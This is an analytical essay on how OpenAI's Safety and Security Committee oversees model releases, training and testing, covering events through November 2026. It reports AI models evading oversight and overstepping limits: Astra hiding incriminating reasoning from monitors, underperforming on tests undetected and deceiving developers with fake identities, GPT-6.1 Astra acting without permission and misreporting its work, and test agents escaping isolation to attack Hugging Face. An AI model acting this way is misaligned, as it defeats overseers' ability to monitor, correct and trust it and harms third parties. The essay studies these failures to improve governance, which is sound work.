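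If the committee says nothing, OpenAI will very probably release the model on Thursday. Paragraph 11 does not affect the launch unless the committee requires something, and under the framework the chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it. Only a literal reading of paragraph 9 gives a different result, because it would require an approval the Group did not have. Even then, the contract or the earlier practice may treat silence as consent.

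Expressing concern would not be enough to delay a release either. If Kolter wrote to managers that the committee was "concerned" about dependence and "would welcome" a delay, they could still launch. The committee should state in writing that it requires the delay, and for how long. This is a reason to take the difference between "request" and "require" seriously, even if Kolter did not mean much by it.

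One argument for the committee staying silent in such a case is that thresholds let managers know in advance what they must do, whereas five directors' unease is unpredictable and may rest on little evidence. If the committee stopped launches whenever it felt uncomfortable, engineers would have less reason to trust the thresholds, and managers might start telling the committee less. But OpenAI can write thresholds only for risks it knows how to measure, and a new kind of product is likely to bring harms the company has not yet measured. Requiring a short trial seems a reasonable compromise, because the trial would produce the missing evidence and the directors could lift the delay if their fears proved wrong.

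### What counts as a major model release

In September 2024 OpenAI promised to brief the committee on "major model releases", a phrase it has not publicly defined. The memorandum does not use the phrase, and under paragraph 11 the committee can halt the release of any model or AI system. The committee can therefore halt a release even if OpenAI's promise of briefings does not cover it.

A separate rule requires capability tests for any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no earlier Safeguards Report addresses. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. A launch can easily meet one of these definitions but not another.

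Updates to existing models are the most common difficulty. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The framework requires new capability tests if an incremental update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. This update probably did not need them, because a model can become more flattering without becoming more capable. Managers could also reasonably have thought the update too small to be a major release, although it reached more people than many new models do.

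The committee's power over an update already in use is less clear than its power over one not yet released. Paragraph 11 allows measures "up to and including" halting a release, and withdrawing a model from its users arguably goes further than that. But OpenAI runs its chatbot as a continuing service, so the committee could argue that withdrawing an update only halts its future use. OpenAI also promised the committee reports on how models behave after release, which would be of little use if the committee could not act on them. The question did not arise with GPT-4o, because the company withdrew the update itself.

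If OpenAI releases a model without a public safety report, staff may still have written an internal Capabilities Report, since OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments". The committee can then ask for the internal report, so the lack of publication does not reduce its power. Alternatively, staff may have decided that the framework did not apply and written no report. This is more serious, because OpenAI could skip the tests, the publication and the briefing on the basis of one judgment that the model is minor. OpenAI's executives have already disagreed on such a judgment, over GPT-4 Turbo.

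ChatGPT was a new product built on an old model when it launched in 2022. The framework now covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, but only if they make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Letting customers retrain a model would often meet this test, because they might remove its safeguards. Putting the same model in a talking toy probably wouldn't, since the old findings about weapons and cyberattacks would still be correct. Yet the toy would bring in very young users, whom nobody considered when testing the original. Paragraph 11 fits this case better than the framework, because the toy is an "AI system" even if it contains no new model.

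The number of users is a poor guide to whether a release is major when only selected customers can use the model. OpenAI planned to give Astra to a limited group first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, but most people would still call it a major release because of what it can do. The framework clearly covers such a model, because it applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and it lists limiting access to trusted customers as a safeguard.

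If managers called limited access a "preview" and reserved the word "release" for the public launch, the committee could use its power to halt only after the first customers had received the model. It would make more sense to count access for the first customer outside OpenAI as a release, and any large widening of access as another. Customers who have passed checks are safer than the general public, so directors who approve access for those customers have not approved it for everyone.

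Two simple criteria would cover most of these cases. A release could count as major if the model has new dangerous capabilities, or if it changes what a large or especially vulnerable group can use. The first criterion covers Astra, and the second covers the toy, the GPT-4o update and the hypothetical voice model. Managers would still have to make estimates, but the committee could check them afterwards against the number of users.

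### Briefings and the right to ask

The committee depends on managers for information, which limits all these powers. Even with an unlimited power to halt, it would approve a dangerous model if everything it read was reassuring.

The committee's rights to information are fairly strong on paper. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can require reports and information from management as necessary for the board's oversight, so it need not rely on briefings alone. OpenAI also commits to documenting the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. The committee can ask for these documents and compare them with what managers said in the meeting. This would catch the sort of error Altman allegedly made about the three GPT-4 features.

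The committee might also hear from staff. Any employee may request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information, so managers would find it hard to keep a bad result entirely to themselves. Employees may also report suspected breaches of the framework through the company's own procedure, but the framework does not require anyone to pass these reports to the committee.

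A director who suspects that a briefing is misleading can use these rights to ask for the full report, but that report cannot include results from a test nobody ran. The voice model's Capabilities Report, for example, could be complete and accurate and still contain nothing about lonely users.

The committee's best answer is to combine its two powers by refusing to let a model be released until managers have produced the evidence, even if they must run a study they had not planned. Such refusals need not be dramatic, and Kolter has testified that requests for more data sometimes delayed models. They also make missing information a problem for managers, who want to launch, instead of for the committee.

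Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told the Associated Press that the 2025 commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could remain words on paper. The AP reported that he was cautiously optimistic, partly depending on whether the committee could hire staff. Staff would help the committee judge the evidence, but they could not review a launch that managers had classed as minor and never mentioned. Managers could close most of this gap by giving the committee a calendar of every planned launch, with a sentence explaining why each was classed as it was.

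## What is known of the committee's part in actual releases

The Safety and Security Committee can very probably halt a release, but its written powers do not show whether it has ever affected one. Several kinds of evidence could show that:

- a recorded decision, such as a minute or resolution about a named model;
- a delay that OpenAI or a director attributes to the committee;
- a condition that the committee imposed, such as an extra test or a smaller first group of users;
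- testimony from a member that the committee did any of these things.

Meeting minutes would be the best evidence of the committee's part in a release, because they are written at the time and name the model. Testimony comes later and can be vague. A statement that the committee "reviewed" a model is weaker still, since directors can review a model and change nothing.

The public evidence so far is general testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and one statement that the committee reviewed a named model. Nobody appears to have said publicly that the committee delayed a named release or set conditions on one.

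### Kolter's refusal and his later testimony

O'Brien reported that Kolter, in his Associated Press interview of November 2025, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. It is hard to infer anything from this, because a chair might refuse to answer either to avoid embarrassment if the committee had never stopped a launch or to protect its relations with managers if it had stopped several.

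He gave more detail at the Musk trial six months later, testifying that the committee had formally requested delays and that its requests for more data had sometimes held models up. If that is accurate, the committee has affected at least some launches.

Kolter's testimony has limits as evidence. OpenAI was a defendant, and evidence that its nonprofit supervised the business properly helped its case. A request for data might delay a launch by two days or two months. Kolter does not appear to have linked the delays to named models, so outsiders cannot compare his account with launch dates or ask what worried the committee. His answers do show that he can describe the committee's work in general terms without revealing its members' discussions.

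### The o1 models of September 2024

The clearest public link between the committee and a particular model concerns o1, OpenAI's first series of models trained to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Four days later, in the update that made the committee independent, OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the results of o1's safety evaluations and the criteria for judging whether it was fit to launch. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment.

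The committee saw the criteria as well as the results, which is useful because directors who see only that a model passed have to trust whoever set the criteria.

But OpenAI did not give the date of the review, the committee's conclusion or any change that it asked for. The date matters because the board adopted the committee's new authority only on 15 September. If the committee reviewed o1-preview before its launch, Altman and several of his staff were presumably still members. If the independent committee did the review, the public had probably already started using the model. An early review could still have influenced the full version of o1, which came out in December, but the episode is poor evidence that an independent committee used its power before a launch.

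### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This release is a harder test of the committee's role, because the committee should examine a launch like this closely if it examines any.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion only the night before. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

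By 1 September, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. In tests led by experts, the model built an attack that, once a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protective barriers and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it found and used two others that nobody had known about, according to OpenAI.

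In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added monitoring that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorisation, and limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The release began two days later with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

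OpenAI did not name the person or body that made the decision. It wrote in its 1 September announcement that "we" had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and that "we believe" the safeguards are sufficient. Business Standard reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice president overseeing safety work, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, answered reporters' questions that day. They spoke for the company and did not claim to have made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

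The announcement does not mention the committee or the board. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains why the company had slowed its work on new models, and it does not mention them either. The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers seven points about the launch, but not the committee's review.

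Syzov (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. However, the published rules leave it unclear whether a launch needs the committee's agreement, and the article does not report that the committee met, voted or asked for anything. It says that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety since then.

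The delay to Astra is not good evidence of the committee's influence either. Once a model might be Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so managers had to slow down whatever the directors thought. The committee could have required that access be limited to a small group, but the framework already lists this as a safeguard, and managers could easily have chosen it themselves.

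The committee would have had plenty to ask about in Astra's system card. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. Yet monitoring that reasoning was one of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI answered that these results came mostly from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. This answer is reasonable, but a director might still have asked for more testing before accepting it.

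On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. Paul Christiano joined the committee the same day, so he was not yet a member when OpenAI decided to release Astra.

Later that month, the British government's AI Security Institute published results that seemed to conflict with OpenAI's. In the institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI had found Astra much more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope. Both findings may be right, since the tests were different and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.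 The committee's review would look much better if its members had asked for outside tests of this kind before 3 September, and much worse if they had seen the results and not followed them up.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

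Mint, relaying the Journal's report, said that in internal tests the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. These faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may never find out that the model exceeded its instructions, and so may be unable to correct it.

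One improvement was that the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities, and *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes the need to find "the right line" between them. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are limits that people set on purpose.

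Jain is the only OpenAI official these reports quote on the reasons for the decision. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and "when we ship it to users". In the quoted remarks, Jain explains the decision but does not say who made it. CBS News and Mint attribute it to OpenAI and do not mention the committee.

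When Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", he is objecting that a private company, rather than a government, decides whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough to release. He does not discuss who made the decision inside OpenAI, so the phrase is not evidence that managers acted without the directors.

The committee may have had nothing to decide, because if staff reject a model in internal tests and managers agree, nobody proposes a release. Managers also had their own reason to be strict, since OpenAI had identified unauthorised actions by the model as one of two main ways in which a model as capable as Astra could cause severe harm. Alternatively, managers may have described the results to the committee, seen that its members would object, and dropped the launch before a vote. OpenAI could have issued the same statement in either case.

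The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual event for developers, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to models from its competitor Anthropic. He expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about safety. The financial cost of the decision is decent evidence that somebody at OpenAI took the test results seriously, but it doesn't show whether that person was a manager or a director.

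Christiano, a new director, had been on the committee for 19 days by then and may have influenced the decision. OpenAI was also under pressure from several recent incidents in which its AI agents had escaped their limits, and it had just paused training on its most capable models. Either of these could explain the decision on its own.

### Whether an unseen veto is idle

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. A sceptic would say that its veto has no effect, and that managers release what they want while five part-time directors read the reports. A defender would say that managers fix or drop weak models because they know the committee can stop them, so a committee that works well would rarely need to halt a release.

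The defender's argument is sound in principle. An employee who knows that the finance department will reject a first-class flight books an economy seat, so the department has no rejection on record. But the argument holds only if managers believe that the committee would stop a launch, and they might come to doubt this if it never did. A private refusal would be enough to maintain the belief, because managers would remember it.

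The two explanations do lead to different expectations, as the table sets out.

| Where to look | If the veto is idle | If managers act in anticipation of it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | Managers keep or drop them for reasons of their own | Managers fix or drop them before the committee's review | OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra but did not say who decided |
| The committee's requests | None changes a launch | A few change launches, and they become rarer as managers learn what the committee will accept | Kolter testified to some, apparently without naming the models |
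| Internal planning | Nobody discusses what the committee would think | Managers add tests or time with the committee in mind | Nothing |
| Launch dates after the committee meets | They do not move | They seldom move, because managers have already dealt with the problems | The dates of meetings on particular models are not public |

Kolter's testimony counts against the extreme form of the sceptic's view, that the committee is completely idle. It also suggests a third explanation, that the committee occasionally uses its power and nobody announces it, which fits the evidence better. The testimony does not show that managers hold models back because they fear a halt, since a request for more data is much milder than a veto.

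The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence that managers anticipate the committee's veto, though it looks like a good example. Suppose, for illustration, that managers would have shelved a model with those test results 80% of the time if they didn't fear a veto, and 90% of the time if they did. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability that managers feared a veto from 50% to about 53%. The evidence would be much stronger if managers without an effective committee would have released the model 80% or 90% of the time, but there is no good reason to think so.

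AI companies have held models back without the committee's involvement, and Kobie mentions two cases. In 2019, five years before the committee existed, OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 because it considered the model too dangerous to publish. Anthropic, whose releases the committee does not oversee, has offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations. Companies evidently hold models back for various reasons, including their managers' own fears and the damage a bad release would do to their reputation.

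The release of GPT-6 Astra also does little to support the sceptic's view. A passive committee would have let the launch go ahead, but an attentive one could also have allowed it after examining the safeguards and agreeing with managers that they were sufficient.

Public evidence therefore cannot show with any confidence whether managers anticipate the committee's objections, the committee is idle, or it uses its veto privately. Internal documents could show this more easily than another launch. A remark such as "the committee will not accept this" in planning papers for GPT-6.1 Astra would be good evidence that the veto had an effect. Comparing launch plans from shortly before and after committee meetings would also help, as would checking whether managers ran more tests after the committee gained the power to delay releases in September 2024. An increase in testing would be imperfect evidence,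 because the models became more capable at the same time and needed more testing for that reason alone.

### Confidential deliberation and published decisions

Kolter had a reasonable case for keeping the committee's proceedings confidential. Members need to be able to ask naive questions, change their minds and tell managers bluntly that a test is poor. Managers will be more open about a model's faults if they don't expect to read about them in a newspaper. Some of the material would also be dangerous to publish. When OpenAI announced that Astra had found two unknown flaws in V8, it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers, and publishing the committee's full papers could have helped attackers.

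Publicity might also make the committee less willing to act. A public halt could embarrass the company and upset investors, especially if OpenAI is preparing to list its shares, so directors might prefer raising concerns privately with managers to issuing a formal order. Managers might send the committee only models they were sure it would approve.

These are good reasons to keep the discussions secret, but weaker reasons to conceal the result. Courts publish their judgments and keep the judges' conversations private. The committee could likewise publish its decision on a model without reporting who argued for it.

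The case for publishing the committee's decisions is that the people the nonprofit serves have no other way to see whether the committee does its job. OpenAI publishes its procedures, for example in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so people can read how the committee is supposed to oversee a launch, but not whether it did so for a particular model. Publication would also give directors more reason to take care over their decisions.

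The committee's work does not yet meet the standard Christiano set for AI developers, "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that OpenAI released one model and shelved another, but not what the committee contributed to either decision.

OpenAI's other disclosures make complete secrecy about the committee's decisions harder to defend. It announced the committee's review of o1 within days of the launch. It has since publicly admitted that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions. A sentence about what the committee decided would reveal far less than either admission.

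On balance, the committee should deliberate in private and publish its decisions afterwards. A few lines in each system card would be enough. They could give the dates when managers first told the committee about the model and when the committee reviewed it, whether the committee objected or required changes, and which members recused themselves because of a conflict of interest. If a change involved a security flaw, the card could say only that the committee had required a change, and leave the details until the software's makers had fixed the flaw.

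The entry would have to appear for every major release. If OpenAI mentioned the committee only when its involvement looked impressive, readers could learn nothing from the system cards that left it out. Models that never reach the public have no such card, so the committee would need to report on them separately, perhaps once a year. It could state how many planned releases it had considered, how many it had delayed or changed, and how many were withdrawn by managers before it reached a decision. The last figure would be the most informative about whether managers anticipate the committee's objections. Managers can also withdraw a model for commercial reasons, so the committee would have to record the reason they gave at the time.

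## Oversight of training and testing before a release

The Safety and Security Committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but that power cannot prevent harm that a model causes before anyone proposes to release it. Such harm can occur during training, during tests of what the model can do, or during internal deployment, when employees use the model in their own work. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. By the end of September OpenAI had paused training twice, and in November California sued both the Foundation and the Group.

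### The committee's powers before a release

On paper, the committee's job covers model development, which includes training and testing, as well as releases. When the committee became independent in September 2024, OpenAI gave it oversight of safety and security measures for "model development and deployment", and the California memorandum uses the same phrase.

The committee's power to act on them is less clear. It can require reports from managers, which would include a report on a training run. Under paragraph 11 of the memorandum it can also require "mitigation measures", and a more secure testing environment would surely count as one. Its power to stop a training run is more doubtful, because the strongest measure listed in paragraph 11 is halting a release.

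The committee could best argue for such a power by citing its effective approval right, which Not For Private Gain quotes as covering the Group's "actions relating to safety and security". Training a model that may be able to break into computers seems to be such an action. But the memorandum ties the right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, and outsiders do not know whether managers consulted the committee about training at that time.

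The Preparedness Framework also applies before a launch. It requires safeguards while OpenAI develops a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework also covers internal deployment. The companion framework of May 2026, by contrast, applies mostly to models that outsiders can use.

The rule on Critical models works only if OpenAI knows what level a model has reached. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, so none of the models involved in the July attack had that rating at the time.

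### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents copied some of Hugging Face's private code and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

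KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own testing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Not For Private Gain writes that OpenAI made the connection after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. In both accounts, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so OpenAI's managers could not have told directors about it while it was going on.

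Directors could have been told about earlier warnings. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, says that the agents first breached the company's internet boundary on 26 May and that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. Not For Private Gain adds that staff linked the 27 June activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the attack followed that month.

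Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. If it did not, the reason may simply be that staff who saw no need to stop a test did not think to tell the directors. The board had the same weakness in 2022, when it heard about a launch only if Altman thought it worth mentioning. For a company whose models can attack computer networks, an escape during testing is the kind of central risk that directors are expected to monitor under the *Marchand* decision.

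Telling the committee on 27 June might have changed nothing, because directors would have received the staff's opinion along with the facts and had little basis for overruling people who could read the agents' records. There was a better opportunity between 4 and 7 July, when the agents had already done visible damage, the tests had stopped, and managers had to decide whether to restart them. Directors could have asked why the company was confident that its repair would hold, even if they didn't understand the server.

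The clearest public statement of the committee's role concerns the review that followed the incident. On 24 July a spokesperson said that OpenAI was conducting it with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It makes sense for directors to supervise such a review, because managers were investigating their own failure. "Oversight" could mean that the committee chose the outside investigators and questioned them alone, or that managers briefed it on the results. OpenAI later published its own technical report and an independent one it had commissioned.

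Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the committee as the incidents came to light, and what the committee did in response. The request is reasonable, because OpenAI could answer most of it with two or three dates that would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

### The pauses in training and internal use

OpenAI interrupted its own work at least three times that summer, and one of those interruptions was to an internal deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company gave some employees a model built to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model took unwanted actions of a kind that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

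This episode shows a limit of reviewing a model only before its release. If the committee had read the results of the older tests, it would have seen nothing wrong, because the faults appeared only once people had used the model for real work. Internal deployment can therefore produce evidence that directors need, but it also exposes the company, and perhaps others, to faults that no one has found yet.

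The August pause was larger. OpenAI announced on the 18th that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI cited the July attack and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

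On 20 September, a model in training got around its isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that summarised the company's later account.

OpenAI announced these measures in the company's name. Its August post did not mention the committee or either board, and IT Home's summary of the September halt describes no role for directors. Managers very probably made the decisions to stop, and they should, because no committee can act quickly enough. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they should pause the work. OpenAI has since built a "Control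 Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Restarting takes much longer, as the table shows.

| Decision | Time available | Could directors have taken part? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an alert about a running model | About 30 minutes under the August rules | No |
| Resume cyber tests after the crash of 4 July | 3 days | Yes, in an emergency call |
| Resume the training paused before 18 August | 2 weeks | Yes |
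| Restart the largest training run | At least 10 days, from 18 to 28 August | Yes |
| Resume training after 20 September | 11 days | Yes |

The committee may have taken part in some of these decisions without any announcement. If it did not take part, lack of time would be a poor excuse, because even three days is enough for five people to hold a call if they are told there is a decision to make.

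### OpenAI's new rules on sign-off

OpenAI proposed a check on training itself in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the aviation and nuclear industries use to argue in full, with evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and thought it would be hard to make one for AI as rigorous as those industries' safety cases, because new abilities emerge in each generation of models.

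Requiring a safety case for continuing a training run is sensible, because nobody has a trained model to test before the run begins and the most useful evidence arrives partway through. A company that had to renew its safety case at intervals could stop training when the model began to behave differently from what the case assumed.

A safety case protects people only if it is read by someone who can refuse to approve the run. The Indian Express lists mostly technical measures from the guidelines, such as better isolation, records that agents cannot alter, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Urgent alerts go to an on-call employee, and none of the listed measures gives directors a role. The guidelines also do not cover internal or external deployment.

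On 18 November OpenAI described a broader system with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, it trains and tests models in isolation. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company has also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it now monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools.

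Directors may have a role in this system, but OpenAI does not commit to giving them one. It writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the committee. Taken literally, this allows a model to move into internal deployment without either body having looked at it, and the committee's oversight could come afterwards. The sentence may loosely describe a stricter internal rule. If so, OpenAI could easily say which decisions always go to the committee.

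The reviews also come at the end of a stage, but the July attack happened in the middle of one. It arose from testing, which belongs to the research stage even if OpenAI has already released the model, so a review before internal deployment would not have prevented it. The September guidelines address that danger better because they apply during training, but they would need to cover testing too. OpenAI presented them as initial guidance that it expected to change.

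### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, three safety researchers wrote to the committee. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the July attack. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni had worked on alignment tests and taken part in the investigation. All three knew a lot about the period before a release, when the committee has the least information.

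Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, made three requests:

- OpenAI should keep its public promise to place independent safety auditors inside the company, with access like that of employees, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw it.
- It should preserve the monitorability of its models, meaning people's ability to spot bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Until there is a safe alternative, it should not adopt designs that reduce this ability further.
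- It should continue to let safety researchers raise concerns and work closely with outside organisations, under rules clear enough that nobody has to guess what is allowed.

The second request is the strongest argument in the letter for involving directors early. A company chooses a model's design before or during training. If the design makes the model's reasoning harder to read, the committee will discover this in the test results months later, when the company can only accept the harder-to-read reasoning or discard an expensive model. Monitorability had already fallen in models of Astra's class, and Korbak had worked on finding out why.

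Much of the rest of the letter answers accusations circulating about its authors. They denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak said he had followed the policies in force during an investigation for which OpenAI was still writing the rules. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed of his contacts with other companies and had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for this access to be removed, but the IT department failed to act, and that she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared "board-level memo", which its authors say nobody had raised with them.

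These are the accusations as the accused describe them, and OpenAI may have had other evidence or reasons. A company investigating a serious security failure can legitimately dismiss people for disclosing confidential material, but the letter alone cannot show whether OpenAI did that or used confidentiality as a pretext for removing awkward employees.

The committee is better placed to find out. Balesni wrote that he was discussing his work on monitorability with "board members and the C-suite", and that he believed senior people supported it. If so, at least one director should know what he had permission to do. The committee could ask that director, read the messages, and hear from the managers who ordered the dismissals.

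Beyond fairness to three people, the committee has a practical reason to do this. It depends on regular contact with safety staff to hear what managers leave out. An employee who doubted a decision to resume a test, such as OpenAI's on 7 July, would be less likely to tell a director after seeing colleagues dismissed without a clear explanation. The authors say their former colleagues were already afraid to speak. They would naturally think so, but the committee could check this with a few confidential conversations.

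The letter to the committee was also addressed to the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, and it states that all three "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The Council's name suggests that it gives advice, and it has no part in the release procedure in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Of the three bodies, only the committee has a clear right to require something of managers.

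OpenAI made some progress on the first request in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will make two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

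The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised on 12 September. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

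Those limits matter less for directors than for the public, because the committee could read the full reports in private. OpenAI would only have to let the assessors send the reports directly to the committee. The committee's members would then have, for the first time, regular evidence about training that had not come through the company's managers.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

In September 2026, less than a year after signing the memorandum with OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

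Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested models. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum. He is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

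Bonta says OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, because it knew of the models' dangers and still tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws and "without proper oversight". He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it broke its internal policies. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

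If the figure is right, an obvious question is how many of the 80 the committee heard about, and when. Some may have been trivial, but directors who learned only of the worst one could not have seen that escapes were becoming routine, which would have been a better warning than any single report.

The opening of the complaint names the Foundation and the Group as defendants and refers to them together as "OpenAI", without separating what each did. The difference matters for the directors because the Group trains and tests the models, so any fault of the Foundation's would presumably lie in how it supervised the Group. The Foundation supervises the Group on safety mainly through the committee.

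Bonta quotes "current and former employees" on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Paul Christiano, a committee member and former employee, used almost the same words when he joined the board in September. If Christiano is one of the employees Bonta means, the state is using his warning in a case against the nonprofit he helps to direct.

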